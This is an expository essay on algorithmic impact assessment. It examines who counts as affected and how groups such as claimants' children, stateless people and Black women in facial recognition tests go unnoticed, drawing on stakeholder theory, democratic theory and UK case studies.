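# Who is left out of algorithmic impact assessment: affected communities that go unnoticed or have no say

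## What an algorithmic impact assessment is, and the argument that it misses people

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured process in which an organisation records whom a computer system may affect, what harm it may do and what the organisation will do about it. It usually happens before anyone uses the system. These systems make decisions about people or help officials make them. For example, they score defendants for the risk of reoffending, rate teachers, match children to schools or direct police patrols. There is no generally accepted version of the process, and the name covers anything from a questionnaire to a public inquiry.

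Suppose a city wants software to look for fraud in welfare applications, as Amsterdam has tried to do. The software compares each new application with past ones and gives it a score. Applications with high scores go to an investigator before the city pays. The developer builds the software, the deployer (here the welfare office) uses it on people, and the assessor carries out the impact assessment. One office may do all three jobs.

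The assessor begins by describing what data the system uses, what its scores mean and what officials do with them. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal from the AI Now Institute in New York, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) argue that the description must cover more than the software, because the effect of a risk score depends on how judges or police officers supply its inputs and read its outputs. The agency must also decide what counts as a system. The definition should exclude tools such as spell-checkers, but one that covers only the profiling of individuals would exempt policing tools that score neighbourhoods.

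The assessor next lists the people affected, who include the applicants and presumably the partners and children who live on the same payment. The assessor then estimates how often the software will flag an honest application, whether that happens more to some groups than to others, and how long a flagged family waits. These estimates are partly hypothetical because they depend on what would happen if the city bought something else or nothing at all. The assessment also lists safeguards, such as a quick appeal or a limit on how long an investigator may hold up a payment. The city then publishes the assessment, ideally before it signs a contract and with a summary that people without technical training can follow.

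Finally, the city has to answer to someone. Writers on the subject draw on the sociologist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain its conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and impose consequences. If the welfare office writes, reads and approves the assessment itself, there is no forum. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of five older kinds of impact assessment by the research institute Data & Society, lists this merging of actor and forum among the standard ways the process fails. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, add the public as a third party that can make demands of the forum through the courts. Without that pressure, they argue, a regulator drifts towards the priorities of the companies it oversees.

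### From gas wells to software

Algorithmic impact assessment is modeled on environmental impact assessment. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies in the United States must study a proposed project's effects on its surroundings before they approve it. Data & Society describes a case from 2014, when the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Anadarko hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water, the vulnerable species and the historic remains. They then compared the project's likely damage with that of a smaller project and of no project. The Bureau of Land Management, a separate agency, published the study, accepted comments from anyone, and issued the permit.

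Reisman and colleagues applied the idea to software. In one of their cases, the data-analysis company Palantir had given the New Orleans police its platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After a journalist exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Under their proposal, a public agency would disclose every such system before acquiring it, whether or not it pays for the system, and carry out its own assessment. It would also plan access for outside researchers and invite public comment. People could then challenge a deficient assessment before an oversight body or a court. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

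They already saw that assessors might miss people, because officials predicting a social harm have to make assumptions about lives they may know little about. The findings often reflect the dominant culture and leave out marginalised groups, meaning groups with less access than most to money, rights, institutions or public attention. Their example is a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas. The environmental assessment did not predict that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents reached a multi-million-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration.

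The proposed protection against such omissions was the notice and comment period, which protects people who see the notice, recognise themselves in it and have time to reply. Reisman and colleagues concede a similar limit on technical audits, since not everyone has the time, knowledge or resources to examine a system. They therefore say communities should be able to suggest researchers they trust to do it for them.

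### Impacts and harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, gave a more general reason why harms drop out. They argued that an "impact" is a measure that institutions construct and settle on so that they can act, and that it stands in for the harm people suffer. An environmental assessor measures the concentration of a pollutant in a river, while the harm is illness or an inedible crop. In Data & Society's algorithmic example, a hiring program makes more errors about women than about men. The impact is the difference in error rates, and the harm is the job that somebody unfairly did not get. In the benefits example, the impact might be the rate of false alarms, which would be the same whether an investigator took two days or two months to clear a family. The harm might be the rent that the family could not pay while it waited.

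In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-welfare office uses a score to help screeners decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The software predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Metcalf and colleagues take up the writer Virginia Eubanks's objection that both events are actions by neighbours and officials, not abuse itself, so a model trained on them also reflects whom those people have tended to suspect.

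Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar is more troubling because the assessors did ask people. By the time Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility in 2018, more than half a million Rohingya had fled Myanmar for Bangladesh. The consultants visited Myanmar and interviewed about 60 stakeholders and people whose rights might be affected. They reported impacts on security, privacy, freedom of expression and other rights. According to Data & Society, the word "refugee" does not appear in the report. Many of the people worst hit were by then in camps across the border, and the consultants grouped what they heard under abstract rights, which left little room to describe the flight itself.

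Someone chooses which impacts go on the list. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, call this an ethical choice because it puts some communities' concerns ahead of others'. It also favours impacts that are easy to count. For example, a project's effect on the tax base is simpler to assess than its effect on a neighbourhood's feeling of cohesion. Assessors also can't confirm on their own that the list is complete, because they judge an assessment by whether it detects the possible harms, but learn what those harms are by doing an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this circularity the "assessor's regress", and they think only a legitimate forum that draws on several kinds of expertise, including that of affected communities, can resolve it.

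They go further, arguing that the people who suffer most are the least likely to show up in the measures and have the least power over the process. They cite research on pollution and race, which applies to algorithms only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable. The works from 2021 and 2022 also share most of their authors, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

### Two traditions of taking part

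If assessors cannot foresee every harm themselves, they could involve the people affected by the system. One precedent is participatory design, in which the future users of a technology help to shape it. Kuhn and Winograd, in *Participatory Design*, trace the field to Norway in the early 1970s, where the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give workers more influence over the computers entering their workplaces. He also helped to create a national agreement on unions' rights in such decisions. Swedish and Danish projects followed. According to Bauhaus Dessau, the unions had approached the researchers because they needed to know which developments to aim for and which to avoid. The method relied on what *Participatory AI* (2025) describes as mutual learning, in which designers study how people work now and workers learn what the technology could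 do. It also had a political purpose, which *Power to the People?* (2022) identifies as workplace democracy, with more control for workers over wages and the allocation of tasks.

Norwegian metalworkers had advantages that a benefit applicant lacks. Their employers knew who they were, they could meet at work, and a union could bargain for them.

American city planning supplied the other precedent. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, wrote after serving as chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. She ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome:

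| Rungs, from the bottom | What citizens can do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nothing: officials use the meetings to win support or to "cure" the residents |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Hear, speak and at most advise, while officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate, hold the majority of seats, or run the programme |

New Haven, Connecticut, occupied two different rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation within a few years. Officials called about 300 residents of the Hill neighbourhood to a meeting about a proposal already drafted without them, and asked for a show of hands on questions such as who favoured a health clinic. Arnstein treats this as a classic misuse of consultation. The residents later demanded control, and their own corporation eventually received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and 11 of the 21 seats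 on the board.

She acknowledged that the ladder has limits, since neither officials nor the poor form a single bloc. She also listed serious objections to community control: it may cost more, break up public services and let opportunists within a minority group exploit their neighbours. A federal staff study she cited found that, in most of the programmes, the residents who took part came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the very poor.

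### The argument in steps

Critics of impact assessment can use these materials to make the following argument. In this argument, to "contest" a system means to challenge one of its decisions, or its use altogether, through a process that can change the outcome.

1. Assessors fail to notice some of the people whom a system affects.
2. Those people often cannot find out about the system, or cannot understand it.
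3. They often cannot contest it.
4. Nobody else reliably reports their harms.
5. So assessments understate those harms unless these people take part, with some power over the result.

An assessor might think of a harm unaided, or learn of it when the people affected speak up or bring a formal challenge, or when a charity or caseworker reports it for them. According to premises 1 to 4, all of these routes tend to fail. The inability to contest a score matters mostly for later assessments. Nobody can appeal a score before the city issues it, but an assessor who repeats the work every two years could learn a good deal from appeals. The premises describe tendencies, so one vigilant charity would not refute the argument, but evidence that charities and caseworkers generally report such harms well would weaken it considerably.

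The premises do not fully support the conclusion. If premises 1 to 4 are true, assessors need what affected people know, but a city could learn this through careful interviews while keeping every decision to itself. To justify the words "with some power over the result", the argument needs a further premise, that organisations ignore what they are merely told.

Arnstein gives evidence on both sides of that premise. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities came to share significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from citizens. In Denver, though, consultation alone changed the plan. Planners had assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education classes. After residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, the planners agreed to replace the classes with credit institutions.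 Consultation is sometimes enough, so the premise can only be a claim about how often it fails.

"Ignore" can also mean two things. The welfare office might record that flagged families fall behind on their rent and buy the software anyway. That may be a bad decision, but the assessment hasn't understated the harm. Or the office might hear about the rent and leave it out because the form has a box for error rates but none for arrears. Then the assessment does understate the harm. Power over what assessors measure would fix this, and that is much less than a veto. People who think residents should control the programmes that govern them may want a veto too, but their argument rests on democracy and would hold even if assessors never missed anyone.

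Premise 1 is a problem for even the modest version of the remedy, because an assessor cannot invite people whom nobody has noticed. Data & Society points out that some communities do not know that a system could harm them or that there is a process for raising their concerns.

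## Who counts as affected

Judging whether an assessment left people out requires a test of who should have been included. Management theorists, designers and philosophers of democracy have proposed such tests, mostly for other purposes. Some people whom a fraud-scoring system could harm count as affected under one test but not another.

### Stakeholders

R. Edward Freeman brought the word "stakeholder" into management theory in a 1984 book on corporate strategy. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) summarises a wide and a narrow definition of the term. The wide definition includes anyone who can affect, or be affected by, an organisation's pursuit of its purpose. The narrow definition includes only those whose support the organisation needs in order to exist.

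A welfare office depends on the council that funds it, its staff and perhaps its software supplier, but not on the support of any particular applicant. The narrow definition therefore leaves out the people an impact assessment is mainly about. The wide definition includes them, but it also includes newspapers, rival software companies and organised fraudsters, because they can affect the office. A manager planning a strategy may need to consider these groups, but an assessor needs only the part of the wide definition that covers people the organisation can affect.

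Value sensitive design, an approach to technology that the computer scientist Batya Friedman set out in the 1990s, sorts people by their contact with a system. Direct stakeholders interact with the system, while indirect stakeholders don't, though it can still affect them. In the welfare office, the investigator who reads the scores is a direct stakeholder and an applicant's partner is an indirect one. The applicant is harder to place, since she fills in the form that feeds the software but never sees her score. The labels also don't show how badly a system may hurt someone. A child whose family loses its payment is an indirect stakeholder, even though the loss hurts the child more than a badly designed screen hurts the investigator.

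Organisation theorists also distinguish between primary stakeholders, whom a firm affects clearly and directly, and secondary stakeholders, whom its decisions influence but who have no formal contract with it. Ajmani and colleagues adapt this distinction for AI. Their working definition of a secondary stakeholder is someone who influences AI systems broadly but has no direct contract with one.

They interviewed 12 such people, three from each of four groups: researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe three types. The "reluctant data contributor" would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the choice. The activist campaigns for better treatment, often after bad experiences as a worker. The "well-intentioned practitioner" is a researcher or developer who tries to involve people properly but finds that the methods do not reach everyone whose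 data a model uses. One such practitioner writes blog posts to inform the public about language models but cannot know whether the people in her datasets read them.

Ajmani and colleagues also adapt Arnstein's ladder. They argue that people must be informed before they can freely consent or refuse, and must have that freedom before they can have agency, meaning the capacity to shape the outcome. The interviews support the link between information and choice quite well. A woman they call Katie labelled images on Amazon's piecework site, Mechanical Turk, until a task tagging photographs of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for. She had always been free to refuse a task, but until then she hadn't known what she might be agreeing to. Another interviewee, Fiona, took a job as a content moderator after recruiters told her it might be slightly challenging. She ended up reviewing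 gruesome videos from the war in her home country, and did not realise that her work was also training an AI system.

The place of consent in the sequence is less secure, because people can gain power over something they never agreed to. Residents of the Hill neighbourhood in New Haven, for example, won control over a programme that officials had drafted without them. Under this sequence, a benefit applicant could never get beyond the first stage, because she cannot refuse a fraud check without giving up the payment. For people who depend on a public service, power without consent may be the only kind available.

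Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, and volunteers had to report having taken part in AI work or contributed data during the previous two years. People who still didn't know that a company was using their data could not have volunteered. The definition also requires influence on AI, so it excludes people whom a system only affects. That boundary is reasonable for a study of data workers and practitioners, but an assessor who adopted it would not count the child in the flagged family as affected.

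### Affected by a decision, or subject to it

Philosophers of democracy came to the question of who is affected by asking who should have a vote. The people cannot settle this by voting, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) examines a popular answer, that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl liked the principle but also saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because those elections mattered so much to their country.

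The rival "all-subjected" principle gives a say to everyone who must obey an authority's rules. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges appealed to it when she argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. This test depends on people's legal position, not on what happens to them, which makes it easier to list who should have a say. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that everyone in a jurisdiction is equally subject to its decisions, so we can know beforehand whom a decision will affect. Lagerspetz replies that this is true only by stipulation, because he, as a middle-aged academic with little property, is in no position to obey or break many of Finland's laws.

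Applied to welfare, the all-subjected principle would count every resident as affected, because the benefit rules apply to all of them. It would not distinguish a family that lives on the payment from a millionaire who will never claim it. It would also leave out a grandmother abroad who lives on money a claimant sends home.

The all-affected principle handles both cases better, but Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article that it has a deeper flaw. Lagerspetz illustrates it with two people, A and B, and two options, one that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. If the right to take part belongs to those the decision actually affects, nobody can know who has that right until the decision is made.

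Suppose a city can afford either fraud software or extra staff to process applications. The software would affect the families it flags, while the extra staff would affect applicants, who would get their money two weeks sooner. Both groups have something at stake whichever option the city chooses, so it makes sense to include both. But the city could also spend the money on flood defences or a swimming pool, which would benefit someone too, and any money or time has other possible uses. Goodin accepted the implication that, ideally, almost everyone on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. He admitted that this was impractical and asked what feasible arrangement would come closest.

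Impact assessment has a milder form of this problem. If the assessor starts work after the office has decided on software, the applicants who would have gained from extra staff are already missing from the list of affected people, and assessing the software more carefully will not add them.

### Replies to Goodin

Lagerspetz thinks Goodin read the principle correctly, and that this reading makes it useless for drawing boundaries, its original purpose. The idea of a closest approximation doesn't help much either. If the whole world can't decide something, the next-largest group shouldn't necessarily decide it, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

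Counting only probable and serious effects can keep the list short. The version of the principle that Lagerspetz considers most faithful to its supporters' views covers competent adults whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would instead weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects that person. A long list is then less of a problem, because people with little at stake have little influence. Fung and Gray point out that some institutions already work roughly like this. For example, a parent-teacher association is open to a school's parents and teachers but not to the whole neighbourhood.

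Both proposals, however, require an assessor to know the likelihood and size of the effects before listing who is affected, even though the assessment is meant to determine both. This leads back to something like the regress that Metcalf and colleagues described.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin suggests a standard that does not have to be worked out afresh for every decision, based on how frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain people's interactions are. Neighbours used to score highly on all four, so territory was a decent guide to who should vote together. It is a poor guide now that states and companies can do so much at a distance. He adds that the all-subjected principle would not keep the electorate small either, since states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for acts committed abroad, such as counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism.

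Goodin is writing about elections, but his standard suits a welfare office fairly well. Claimants deal with the office month after month, and it controls the money they live on. The resident who would have liked a swimming pool has no comparable relationship with the office.

Goodin argued in 2007 that including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz answers that people also vote from prejudice, from mistaken ideas of their interests and from a wish to control how others live. If a thousand people have something at stake and a million others may vote as well, the million can outvote them. An open public consultation on welfare fraud would run this risk, since people with strong opinions about claimants could easily outnumber the claimants who reply.

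Much of the difficulty goes away once the assessor separates listing people as affected from giving them a say. Goodin's conclusion is alarming because it would grant votes. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence, including a legal duty on decision makers to review how their decisions affect people's interests. The duty to carry out an impact assessment is of this kind. Recording that a fraud system may harm claimants' children takes no power away from anyone else, so the list can be inclusive even if only a smaller group has the right to decide or sit on a board. Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "tripwire" that gives reason to investigate when a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it. An assessor can use the principle this way without settling who ought to vote.

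The list can also stay open. *What Lies in the Shadows of a Stakeholder Analysis* (Mehta, 2023) describes research on women workers in India, including interviews with women at a waste-sorting company in Hyderabad. Mehta's team had mapped stakeholders from documents, but found many of them only through fieldwork. At the sorting plant, one worker's sister had applied for a job before her national identity card arrived. A group of women from the same state, Bihar, persuaded the managers to hire her anyway. They ate together, and some were neighbours. No official chart of the sanitation sector would show that they had a part in hiring. Mehta concedes that this approach takes longer and can produce more material than anyone can sort through. Still, it turns Goodin's problem into a practical one, because an assessor can begin with a provisional list.

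None of this establishes why being affected should matter. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that people who use the principle to argue for global democracy do not specify enough what is wrong with affecting someone who has no say. If the software catches a man claiming benefits under five false names, he is certainly affected, but few people would think that he should help decide whether the city keeps the software. Lagerspetz takes it as obvious that only harms can create a right to take part, and even then someone has to rule out trivial harms and the "harm" that intolerant people feel at their neighbours' private lives. Such a filter makes sense for deciding who gets a say, but it would be dangerous for deciding who is listed as affected, because when the software flags a claim, nobody yet knows whether the claimant is a fraudster.

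### Four hard cases

The tests give the most clearly different results for people at the edge of a system. The table shows the results for a claimant's child, a data labeller abroad (someone who marks up the examples software learns from), a resident near a data centre, and a person whom a service wrongly leaves out.

| Person | Contact with the finished system | Secondary stakeholder, for Ajmani and colleagues | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle |
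|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's child | None | No | Affected, but too young to take part | Subject to the law, but too young to vote |
| Data labeller abroad | Usually none | Yes | Affected by the work, not by benefit decisions | Usually no |
| Resident near a data centre | None, as a resident | No | Affected by the building, barely by any one system | Only if in the same jurisdiction |
| Person wrongly left out | Often none | No | Depends on what the assessor compares | Yes |

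A child harmed by an algorithmic system is the easiest case to include, because any test based on harm will cover her. The only difficulty is that someone else has to speak for her.

It is unclear whose assessment should cover the harm to the labeller. The harm comes from how the developer had the system made, while the welfare office assesses how it will use the system. The office can say that labour conditions are the developer's responsibility. The developer may never carry out an assessment, or may count only the people on whom customers will use the product. Fiona's case is more complicated because she had a contract as a moderator but did not know that it involved AI.

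Assessing systems one at a time can leave out the residents near a data centre. If a centre runs a thousand systems of equal size, each accounts for a thousandth of the noise and the demand for water and power. An honest assessor could therefore judge each system's effect on residents insignificant, even though the residents live with the combined effect. A threshold of "significant" effects, which seemed a sensible answer to Goodin, would then exclude them. The better remedy is probably to assess the data centre itself, as an environmental assessor would assess a gas field rather than each customer's share of the gas.

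The affected people who are hardest to identify are those the system overlooks. Suppose a city uses software to find households that qualify for a heating grant and sends each one a letter. The software misses a widow whose records are incomplete. She had no grant before and has none afterwards, so nothing in her situation has changed. Lagerspetz observes that standard accounts of causation have no place for non-events, and an assessor who looks only for changes will miss her too. The assessor will notice her only by comparing the software with something that would have found her, such as a better model or a caseworker going door to door. Goodin's wide reading is therefore right at least in that an assessor has to consider people whom a realistic alternative would have helped. Those people may have nothing in common except how a model sorts their data, in which case no existing organisation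 will think of them as its members.

### Whose claims managers notice

A group can be listed as a stakeholder and still get little attention. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, proposed that managers prioritize stakeholders by three attributes: power, legitimacy and urgency. A group has power if it can get its way in the relationship. Its claim is legitimate if people regard it as proper, and urgent if it is important and cannot wait. The more of these attributes managers think a group has, the more attention they give it.

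Mitchell and colleagues call a group with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power "dependent", because it needs someone stronger to press the claim. Their example is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska, where local residents could not force the company to act and had to rely on the state government and the courts.

An honest family also seems to be a dependent group when an investigator withholds its payment. The family is entitled to the money and its rent is due, but it has no power over the office. It needs a councillor, a charity or a judge to take up its case, and whether they can properly speak for it is a separate question.

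A family flagged for possible fraud may be in a worse position than the Alaskans, because the theory concerns what managers perceive. If nobody reports how long families wait, managers will not see the claim as urgent. The software's fraud flag also casts doubt on the family's legitimacy. A group with two of the three attributes, urgency and legitimacy, could then appear to have none. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this inference from their theory, but it suggests why an assessor should not simply ask managers which groups matter.

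### Starting from the people most harmed

*Centring the Margins* (Benjamin, 2025) offers a mapping method that reverses the managers' order. The mapper draws a set of rings and puts the people the system affects in the middle, with the most marginalised closest to the centre. The next ring holds the technical parts. The ring after that holds the people whose work builds, runs or resists the system, and the outermost ring holds those who make the decisions, along with the institutions and ideas that shape them. The mapper also divides the map into four kinds of power, taken from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins: structural, disciplinary, cultural and interpersonal. Arrows show who has power over whom, rather than the flow of data as in an ordinary technical diagram. Special markings show gaps in knowledge and places where someone could intervene.

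One of Benjamin's examples is a real system like the imaginary city's fraud software. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses an algorithm to assess applicants for cash advances under Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The algorithm compares each new claim with past ones and flags some for a human reviewer. The department may then reject the claim, and a criminal investigation may follow. Benjamin drew the map from the department's own reports, press coverage and the answer to a freedom of information request.

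Its entries for people whom the system affects include:

- all applicants
- applicants whom the department wrongly rejects
- applicants whom it correctly rejects
- dependents
- previous applicants whose records are in the dataset
- "impacted groups (unknown)"

Benjamin then works outwards from the middle, adding the algorithm, the old data and the application system, followed by the human reviewer. Further out, Benjamin places the department and the government, the National Audit Office (which had warned about bias), the press, campaign groups such as Big Brother Watch, and political hostility to benefits.

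This list is better than most of the definitions would have produced. It includes the children, as dependents, and the people whom the department was right to reject. It also includes previous applicants, whom an assessor could easily forget because the system may never score them again, even though their records were used to train it to detect fraud.

The last entry on the list is the most important but the least satisfactory, because the largely redacted answer to the information request showed, according to Benjamin, that the system was biased but not how or against whom. Benjamin's map of another British system is more specific about who was affected. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to award school-leavers' grades after their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and the algorithm lowered about 39% of the grades. Students protested and went to court, and the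 map includes some of them by name.

The method has its own circularity, since a mapper who wants to start from the people most harmed must already have some idea who they are. Benjamin prefers to use existing records, which spares marginalised people more questions, but anyone missing from those records can appear on the map only as a blank. Benjamin encourages mapping with a wider public to fill such gaps, and accepts that maps of some secretive systems may have more gaps than points. The mapper must also leave some things out to keep the map legible. Benjamin gives the example of a map about inequality, which might set environmental harm aside. That map would also leave out the residents near the data centre.

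Even so, a list of affected groups with a visible redaction is more useful than one that looks complete, because people can see that there is something to ask about. Here they can ask the department, which redacted the answer and so presumably knows more than the public does about who is missing from the list.

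## How affected groups go unnoticed

The critics' first premise, that assessors fail to notice some of the people a system affects, covers several different problems. A person is "invisible" if the assessor doesn't count them among those affected, which can happen even when their details are in the system's database. They may be missing from the data, or be in it but have had no part in the system's design. An average may hide what happens to them. They may lack legal recognition, or they may belong, without knowing it, to a group that exists only in a model's categories. Collecting more data would solve only some of these problems, and it would be dangerous for some people.

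### Missing from the data

People who do not use a technology leave few traces in the data it collects. Hendawy (2025), in *The violence of the majority*, mentions software for improving crop yields in India that has dealt poorly with the problems of smallholders, especially women, who often lack technology the designers assumed everyone had. This is a short opinion piece without figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

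A better-documented omission occurred in a test meant to reveal bias. British police forces use software to compare an unidentified person's face, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with photographs of people they have held in custody. They make about 25,000 such searches a month among some 19 million photographs, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to examine the software, and the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

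The laboratory used images of 401 volunteers, some from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. It searched for their faces in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. For ethnicity, it published separate results only for Asian, Black and white people, because these are the largest groups in the population and in arrest records. It published no separate results for another 24 volunteers, listed as "mixed and other".

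The laboratory could reasonably say that a false-match rate based on 24 people would mean little. The rate would probably also have been too low. The software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnicity, and the custody photographs came only from the three large groups, so the database contained hardly anyone likely to be confused with the 24. Recruiting more volunteers would not have fixed this without a different set of photographs.

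### In the data but absent from the design

The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match can harm somebody in the database, whom the police may now treat as a suspect. It does not directly harm the unknown person on the CCTV recording. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after the software flagged him. He learned about the software only after he complained. The force conceded that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest, but denied racial profiling because officers had also assessed the images.

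Designers can't learn from a database of photographs what a wrongful arrest would mean to the people pictured. In *Making visible the invisible* (2020), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports on workshops it held with disabled people, LGBTQI people and people from Black and minority ethnic backgrounds. One participant in Bristol, who had a young Black son and had already had trouble with the police, explained that families like theirs reject whatever new technology arrives. Another complained that the Home Office introduces such technology without asking, so that it is "imposed on me by the country and the state".

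In Brighton, a workshop participant described airport scanners as a problem for trans people, because the scan reveals that someone is trans whether or not they want it to. The scanner collects plenty of data about a passenger's body, but its designers also needed to know what happens to the passenger when a stranger at the security gate learns that they are trans, which they could not learn from more scans. The workshops gathered people's accounts and fears, so they cannot show how common such incidents are, but they do identify harms that an assessor could look for.

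### Hidden in an average

The police software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and a threshold determines how high the score must be before the software returns a match. At a threshold of 0.9, the National Physical Laboratory found no false matches, but the software found the right person in only about 92% of the searches where that person was in the database. At 0.8 it found the right person in 99% of them. However, it also returned at least one wrong person in 2.7% of the searches for somebody who was not there. That figure is an average of very different rates:

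| Person searched for, at a threshold of 0.8 | Searches that returned a wrong person |
|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The 5.5% false-match rate for Black people combines a low rate for men with a very high one for women, so an assessor who checked sex and ethnicity separately would have missed how high the rate was for Black women. The overall rate also depends on who is in the sample. Black people made up more than a quarter of the volunteers but are about 4% of the population of England and Wales. If the three large groups had appeared in proportion to the population, the same error rates would have produced an overall rate of about 0.7%. The government's *Summary* reports that the software returns a true match in over 99% of searches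 and that "in a limited set of circumstances" it is more likely to wrongly include some groups, but it gives none of the false-match rates.

An average can even improve while a small group's situation gets worse. Suppose a system makes decisions about 10,000 people, of whom 200 belong to a small group. An update then makes the system more accurate for everyone else and less accurate for them:

| | Small group (200) | Everyone else (9,800) | Total (10,000) |
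|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60 errors (30%) | 440 errors (4.5%) | 500 errors (5.0%) |
| After the update | 80 errors (40%) | 392 errors (4.0%) | 472 errors (4.7%) |

A developer who watches only the total will record the update as a success.

Testing a random sample may not reveal the problem either. A sample of 500 people would contain about ten members of the group, though it could easily contain six or fifteen. Suppose that, before the update, the assessor finds three errors among ten members. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from roughly 7% to 65%. The system might be only slightly less accurate for this group than for everyone else, or it might be wrong about most of the group.

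The bottom of that range is still above the overall rate of 5%, so an alert assessor would have a reason to look further. But a sample of ten could easily miss the difference by chance. If the true rate is 30%, more than a third of such samples will contain two errors or fewer, which is compatible with a rate of 5%. The sample is also too small to detect the update's damage, which on average adds one error among the ten.

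To estimate the group's rate to within about five percentage points, the assessor would need to test around 124 of its 200 members. A random sample would need about 6,200 of the 10,000 people to include that many. Sampling the group directly requires testing far fewer people, but the assessor must first know that the group exists and who belongs to it.

Some testing rules address this difficulty by letting testers leave out small groups. New York City requires a bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, and DCWP, the city's consumer and worker protection department, says auditors may exclude a category from the required calculations if it represents less than 2% of the data. The group of 200 makes up exactly 2%, so an auditor could exclude it if it had one fewer member. This rule spares employers from publishing meaningless percentages, but the smallest groups may never find out how a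 tool treats them.

The National Physical Laboratory's standard has a similar weakness. Under the standard, a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a smaller sample makes it easier to pass. The laboratory noted that real differences would have been harder to detect with fewer than 401 volunteers.

In this case the test did detect the difference, so averages don't always hide such differences from assessors. What happened next supports the critics' further premise that organisations ignore what they are merely told. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular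 contact with the Home Office. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system, which was known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm and would test it the following year. In November 2026 the police inspectorate still found that retrospective facial recognition software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence.

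### Without legal recognition

Many systems begin by asking for a document that some people cannot get. International law defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under its own law. Manby (2025) explains in *Statelessness and digital identity* that most stateless people live in the country where they were born, though officials may treat them as irregular migrants. An assessor cannot identify them just by counting people without identity cards, because some stateless people hold documents that do not recognise a nationality, and some people without documents can confirm a nationality with help.

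Digital identity systems can reproduce and even worsen inequalities in civil registration, according to research across Asia and the Pacific summarised in the Global Statelessness Fund's *Who gets counted in a digital world?*

*Designing For The Digitally Invisible* (Xiong, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to design for one such group, the Bajau Laut, a largely stateless maritime people in the Malaysian state of Sabah. It studies a biometric registration system at a community health centre that serves them. Biometric systems identify people by their bodies, for example by a fingerprint or a face, so a clinic can recognise a returning patient who has no papers. The study used action design research, in which researchers help introduce a system in a real setting and draw design lessons from what happens.

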